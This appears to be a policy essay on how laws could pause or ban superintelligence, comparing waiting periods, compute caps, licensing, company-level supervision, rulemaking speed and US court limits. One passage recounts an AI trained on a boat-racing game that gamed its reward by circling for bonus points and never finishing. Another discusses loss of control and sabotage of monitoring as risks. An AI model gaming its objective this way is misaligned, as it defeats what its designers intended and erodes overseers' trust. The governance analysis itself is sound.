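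Anthropic itself has adopted a much shorter version. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, and may lengthen the wait. It has also delayed the first large training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

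Häggström, a mathematician who wants companies to stop, considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. He calculates that even if six more generations of models came before people lost control, the waits would add only 84 days. By the same calculation, Amodei's proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström's objection is strong if nobody uses the extra time to make the next model safer. The delay would be more useful if an agency could extend it whenever tests gave a worrying result, though its length would then depend on the agency's judgement.

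The rule would still have to define when the wait begins, because training often continues for months after the first large run, and what counts as "significantly" more capable. Suppose the threshold were five points on Epoch AI's index, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate. A company could release three updates that each gained two points. None would trigger a wait if officials compared each update with the one before, but the third would if they compared it with the last model that had completed a wait.

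### What an inspector could see

An inspector could check a waiting period much faster than a speed-up factor. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, about as long as Amodei's proposed wait. By contrast, a company could block its research staff's accounts from running the new model, and an inspector could confirm this from access records in a few days. Computer logs could also show which chips held the model's weights, which programs called it and where they saved its output. Officials with the kind of access METR had could compare these records with what employees told them.

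Deciding what counted as improving a future model would be harder. Anthropic lets new models do safety and security work during its 14-day wait. This is sensible because a company may need its best model to find weaknesses in its own systems. But safety research can also make models more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training AI from human preferences, partly to make AI safer. The method later helped turn language models into successful commercial assistants.

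A department's name would be a poor guide to its work. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. There is no sign that Anthropic did this to evade a rule, but the move shows that the same people can do both kinds of work. A company could also describe research as product testing or routine repairs to its computer systems.

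The law could instead be based on where the model's work ended up, regardless of these labels. If code or training data from the new model went into its successor during the wait, the company would have broken the rule, whichever department had asked for it. Companies would have to record which model produced each file, and inspectors could check a sample. But inspectors could not trace an idea that a researcher read in the model's output and later typed in.

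## Can several triggers and a regulator's judgement do what one trigger cannot?

Combining triggers can cover some of the gaps each leaves on its own, but it can't remove the need for judgement. If a small model shows a dangerous ability, or an enormous one seems harmless, somebody has to decide whether the ban applies. The main designs differ in who decides, how early, and what happens when the evidence is unclear. All of them give officials more power and leave companies less certain of the law than a simple numerical threshold would.

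To compare them, suppose a large company plans to build a coding agent called Heron and sell it to software firms. Training Heron will take 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about what 10,000 H100 chips can do in three months. Heron will also turn out to be very good at running AI experiments, but nobody knows that yet.

### Compute first, then tests

A layered system uses training compute to select which models to examine, and test results to determine what happens to them. Suppose the law requires testing for every model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Heron's maker calculates that the training run will exceed this and notifies the regulator. Independent testers examine snapshots during training, and then the finished model. If Heron scores above a published limit on tests of AI research, the ban applies. If it scores well below the limit, the company can sell it. An official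 decides the cases in between.

The decision therefore comes after the company has spent most of the money. Heron is also legal unless the tests show it is dangerous, so an inconclusive result helps the company.

The compute filter saves testers from examining thousands of small models, but it adds a second way to miss a dangerous one. If the filter selects 90% of dangerous models and the tests catch 80% of those, the whole system catches 72%. Lawmakers could instead ban any model that exceeds a compute cap or fails a test. With the same figures, that would catch 98% if the two errors are independent. But it would also ban every harmless model above the cap, and officials would have to test the small models too.

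Whether a statute joins its conditions with "and" or "or" can therefore matter as much as the numbers in it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used "and", so it applied only to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost at least $100 million to train. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), legislators added the cost condition because critics expected cheaper computing to bring many ordinary models over the operations limit.

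Suppose the company uses Heron's answers to train a smaller model, Heron Mini, with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Heron Mini keeps most of Heron's research ability, but nobody examines it because it is below the filter. Something similar happened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini while SB 1047 was awaiting the governor's decision. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

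### Licences and the burden of proof

In a licence system, the law forbids everything above a low limit unless a regulator approves it. If the limit is 10<sup>23</sup> operations, Heron's maker has to apply before training either model. It submits its plans and evidence that the model will be safe, and the regulator can refuse if the evidence is weak. The middle band of MIRI's draft treaty and the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill would work this way.

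If Heron's test results are inconclusive, a layered law lets the company sell it, but a licensing authority can keep it off the market until the company has better evidence. This is a large advantage when the harm might be irreversible.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks licensing also removes the need to define superintelligence. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from 2025, he argued that the law only has to list the harms society won't accept and make each company show that its system won't cause them. A company would not get approval for a very powerful system unless it could show that it would keep control of it. His model was the nuclear industry, where, by his account, a company can't start building a reactor until it has calculated that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years.

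His opponent was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball replied that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. An aviation authority checks many positive claims about a plane's parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, but doesn't require proof that the plane will never crash. Ball doubted that anyone could write an equivalent list of claims for a system that can do almost anything.

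Ball's point is serious, because a reactor designer can work from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable figures for an AI system's goals. A regulator who honestly applied the nuclear standard to superintelligence would have to refuse every application for now. Tegmark would presumably accept that, since he wants a prohibition until scientists agree that the work is safe. But the strictness of the ban depends on the standard of proof, because the same statute would prohibit very little if the regulator accepted a few weeks of good behaviour in tests.

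Licensing doesn't entirely avoid the problem of definition either, because the law must still specify who has to apply. Tegmark suggested covering any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm", but a small company would have to guess which experts count. A low compute limit is clearer, though it would cover many harmless projects. Britain's cloning law can permit only a short list of embryos because few people want anything else, whereas an AI regulator would face many applicants with good commercial reasons to apply.

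### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third design, entity-based regulation, in which the law applies to a company based on the company's own characteristics, whatever model it is training. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. Heron's maker would be under supervision before it planned Heron. It could not escape supervision by making a smaller model, calling a new model an update, or keeping the model for its own researchers.

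They compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers, because AI companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Regulators can approve a drug once because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if it is badly run. Some risks, such as an employee sabotaging the monitoring system or a spy stealing a training method, do not come from a particular model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a capable agent and the other knows a great deal about pathogens.

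This design also gives companies less reason to avoid testing for dangerous traits, because their spending brings them under the law whatever the tests find.

A spending threshold is fairly easy to apply, but the sample wording brings back some vagueness about which spending counts. It covers spending on work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing abilities comparable to typical human cognition or better. This vagueness would rarely matter for a frontier company, which spends far more than $1 billion however the wording is read. A company could also split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and employment law by treating companies under common control as one, and the split would be hard to hide because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers.

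Small companies are a harder problem. Suppose a start-up with a budget of $40 million finds a better training method and uses 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to build Wren, a model as capable as Heron.

| Invented model | Tests above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Licence above 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Supervision above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Tests decide, during and after training | Company must show safety before training | Officials already supervise the company |
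| Heron Mini | Nobody examines it | Company must show safety before training | Officials already supervise the company |
| Wren | Nobody examines it | Company must show safety before training | Nobody supervises the start-up |

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to companies behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer. Those abilities could spread soon. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper.

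Regulators also can't work out what to prohibit from a company's size. Nobody wants to ban every company that spends $1 billion on AI, and the two men leave open whether supervision should mean publishing a few reports or something as strict as nuclear regulation. In a ban on superintelligence, the entity trigger would give inspectors access to the company, where they could see a feedback loop starting before any product appeared. They would still need a licence condition or a test score to know when to stop it.

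### Setting the safety margin

Licences and layered systems both need a numerical threshold, and lawmakers must set it without knowing where the danger begins. Suppose, for illustration, that a panel of experts puts a 5% chance on danger starting below 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, 25% below 10<sup>26</sup> and 60% below 10<sup>27</sup>. The remaining 40% is the chance that it starts higher or never does.

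| Cap | What it admits | What it forbids | Chance that the cap admits dangerous models | Chance that models just above the cap are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Up to half of GPT-4's estimated compute | New training on GPT-4's scale | 5% | 95% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Up to five times GPT-4's | Runs large enough for California's disclosure law | 25% | 75% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Up to 50 times GPT-4's | Only runs above Aguirre's proposed cap | 60% | 40% |

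None of these caps is correct. A cap of 10<sup>25</sup> would very probably forbid many useful and harmless models, while a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> would more likely than not allow a dangerous one. Better evidence could change the percentages, but someone would still have to decide how large a risk to accept.

Lowering the cap from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> removes a 20% chance of allowing a dangerous model, but it also bans all the models in between. If allowing a dangerous model always led to disaster, the lower cap would be worthwhile whenever the disaster was more than five times as bad as losing those models (1 ÷ 0.2). If it led to disaster only one time in ten, the disaster would have to be more than 50 times as bad. People who expect human extinction will think the lower cap is worthwhile on either assumption, and may want to go lower still, while those who expect an expensive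 but repairable accident may not think it is worthwhile.

The panel's average can also hide a deep disagreement. If half the experts thought there was no chance of danger below 10<sup>26</sup> and the other half put it at 50%, the average would be 25%, a figure nobody on the panel believed. A similar division exists. In the debate with Tegmark, Ball guessed that by about 2030 an AI system could have largely solved mathematics and be speeding up AI research without posing the risks Tegmark feared. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before such a system exists. A legislature that averaged their views would be choosing how much weight to give each side, and it should say so.

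The percentages would also soon be out of date. If methods improve tenfold a year, next year's models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations will match this year's trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. The chance that a fixed cap of 10<sup>25</sup> allows a dangerous model would then rise from 5% to 25% after one year and to 60% after two. If methods improve threefold a year, the chance would reach 25% after about two years and 60% after about four.

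### How a good rule goes wrong

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper by lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, calls this kind of decay misspecification. A law is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the law's purpose. The idea comes from AI research, where a system can earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding points instead of a good finishing position. The AI drove in circles collecting bonuses, crashed into other boats and never finished the race.

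One of their examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies worried that people would make perfect digital copies of music. Congress expected people to do this on digital tape recorders, so it wrote a detailed law that required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties and limit repeated copying. The law's definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. Digital tape never became popular at home, and people began copying music on their computers instead. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Act did not apply because the Rio copied its files from a hard drive. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

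Congress had regulated the technology it expected, and a ban built around large training runs could fail the same way. Caputo (2025) warned that developers might be moving away from improving models mainly by enlarging the first training run, which would have serious consequences for rules that assume this approach will continue.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, so that judges can interpret unclear words in light of it. A stated purpose would help with a term such as "training run", which might or might not include a model that keeps learning while customers use it. It would probably not have helped with the 1992 Act, which expressly excluded hard drives. It would help less in an American criminal trial, where the principle of lenity leads courts to resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favour.

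### Ways to update the law

Officials can revise a threshold as it becomes outdated, and the main question is how quickly. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite and consider public comments, publish the final rule and then wait 30 days before it takes effect. With good reason, the agency can instead issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and consider comments afterwards. A legislature can also require reviews at fixed dates. California's SB 53, for example, requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

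The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows faster changes. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip clusters that inspectors monitor, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

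The next table estimates how far a compute cap would loosen during each process. The delays are assumed, because real ones vary widely.

| Process | Assumed delay | Loosening if methods improve 3-fold a year | Loosening if they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change under MIRI's draft | 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Interim final rule | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
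| Ordinary US rulemaking | 18 months | 5 times | 32 times |
| Review every two years | 24 months | 9 times | 100 times |

The emergency power is the only one of these that could respond to a sudden discovery within days. But if the two governments disagree, the old, looser limit returns after 30 days, even if the danger that prompted the change is still there. A treaty could instead keep the stricter limit until both governments agreed to relax it, but they might not trust an appointed official with that much power.

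A legislature could also write the expected decline into the law, for instance by dividing the cap by three every year unless it voted otherwise. Companies could plan years ahead, and the cap would keep falling even if the legislature were deadlocked. If methods improved tenfold a year, the cap would still become about 3.3 times looser in effect each year, so officials would need some power to correct it.

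The United States has a mixed record of updating technology controls quickly. After Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay just within the export limits of October 2022, officials took about a year to issue a rule covering the new chips, although they then put it into effect within a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later warned companies that if they redesigned chips in this way again, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In 2000, officials revised the export limit for supercomputers three times, but they were raising it, as manufacturers wanted. Officials running a ban on superintelligence would have to keep lowering the limit, and each revision would further restrict the companies it affected.

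Revising the number also fails once the measure stops working. By the late 1990s, people could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on the speed of a single machine did little to restrict access to computing power. But the government kept using that measure until 2006. A regulator that can only raise or lower a compute cap would have the same problem if compute stopped predicting what models can do.

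### Licensing without a published standard

Giving officials more freedom to adapt the law makes it harder for companies to know what the law requires. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models for all users.

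The department lifted the controls within weeks. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to actively look for security risks and fix them. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and did not need to.

Ball described the government's approach as licensing in all but name. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Ball has an interest in the matter, since he has joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. But ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which argues for more federal regulation, made much the same complaint about "unspecified criteria".

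The episode is evidence against secret and improvised licensing more than against licensing in general, and it shows that a government can stop a frontier product within a day. A regulator could publish its standards, give reasons for each refusal and let companies appeal. But if the standard were "show that you can keep this under control", publishing it would give a company only a rough idea of what evidence to collect.

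### Lobbying

Wide discretion also gives interest groups a reason to lobby the regulator. Ball's main worry is that established businesses would use an AI regulator to block competition. The regulator might begin by focusing on the risk of extinction, then come under pressure from lawyers, doctors and unions to refuse models that threatened jobs. A statute could prevent some of this by listing the only grounds for refusal, such as loss of control and mass-casualty weapons.

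AI companies might also gain too much influence over their regulator. There are few of them, they pay far better than the government, and they know more about their models than any official does. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked the staff to do it itself. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that the regulator had not properly understood pushed their noses down.

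Lawfare describes a proposal, under consideration by officials in the executive branch, for frontier developers to belong to a self-regulatory organisation. Its rules would bind every member, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Stockbrokers in the United States already work under a body of this kind. An organisation for AI developers could hire experts at industry salaries and change its rules quickly, which would help keep them up to date. It seems much less suitable for deciding when the whole industry must stop, because every member would lose money by agreeing to stop.

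### How much power can Congress hand over?

American courts limit how far Congress can leave these choices to officials. For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

Suppose Congress banned "superintelligence" without defining it, and the new AI department announced that the word covered any model above a certain test score. A judge could consider the department's view but would not have to accept it, so the department might enforce its definition for two years and then lose in court.

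Congress can avoid much of this with careful wording. The Court recognised in *Loper Bright* that a statute may expressly let an agency define a term or fill in details. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its powers and had sensible reasons. A law that told the department to set a maximum score for AI research ability would therefore be much safer in court than one that left the department to interpret a vague word.

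Two other doctrines limit a regulator's discretion. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could make decisions of vast economic and political importance, and a decision to stop frontier AI would surely be one. Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has rarely found that a statute failed this test, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a telephone subsidy whose size Congress had left to officials.

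Old statutes are a riskier basis for controlling AI. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog pointed out that the June order on Anthropic's models raised the unsettled question of whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. A ban that relied on export law might fail on that point alone.

These limits conflict with the need to update the law. A narrow power, such as lowering a compute cap once a year, would probably survive in court but would not let the department adopt a different measure when compute was no longer a useful one. A power to regulate whatever might lead to superintelligence would allow that, but it would be much easier to challenge. A reasonable compromise would be for Congress to list several measures, such as compute, test scores and the use of models in AI research, and authorise the department to set and revise limits on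 each.

### Would somebody still have to build it?

Ball has a more basic objection to a ban that ends when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. He thinks theory alone could not establish that it is safe, so researchers would have to build a superintelligence, or large parts of one, and study it under tight control. Since the ban would stop everyone else, "only the specially sanctioned group is allowed to conduct this research", as he said in the debate with Tegmark. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps run by a cartel of governments.

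In a post that the Marketing AI Institute quoted, Ball pointed out that governments already have armies and police forces, and called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". The condition concerns him more than the prohibition. He told critics that he would have kept quiet if the *Statement on Superintelligence* had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

Mowshowitz collected several replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people can show they share a concern before they agree on a plan. Tegmark observed that campaigners could call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Both are fair defences of a petition, but neither shows how a statute would work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised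 that Ball preferred a permanent ban, because he saw the condition as a concession to people with Ball's views.

Another critic, Simeon, answered the objection more directly. He argued that governments already forbid technologies they consider unsafe without putting all the research in one place, and that developers can show something is safe before they build it. Medicine supports the first point, since many companies run drug trials at the same time. But a drug company can begin with a few volunteers, so a mistake harms few people. If a superintelligence were uncontrollable, even one small trial could be a disaster. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

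Ball's objection therefore depends on where the evidence of safety would come from. If researchers could get it from weaker models and theory, several licensed laboratories could do the work, and no one would need special permission to build the dangerous system first. But if they had to study a real superintelligence, the exception for research would permit what the ban was meant to prevent. Ball's prediction about a single authorised project has some support from the other side of the debate. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their restrictions after, among other things, creating a "globally-monitored AI development project".

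The objection has less force against the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently, so nobody would have to prove it safe. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but it would then have to decide who could build the first superintelligence.
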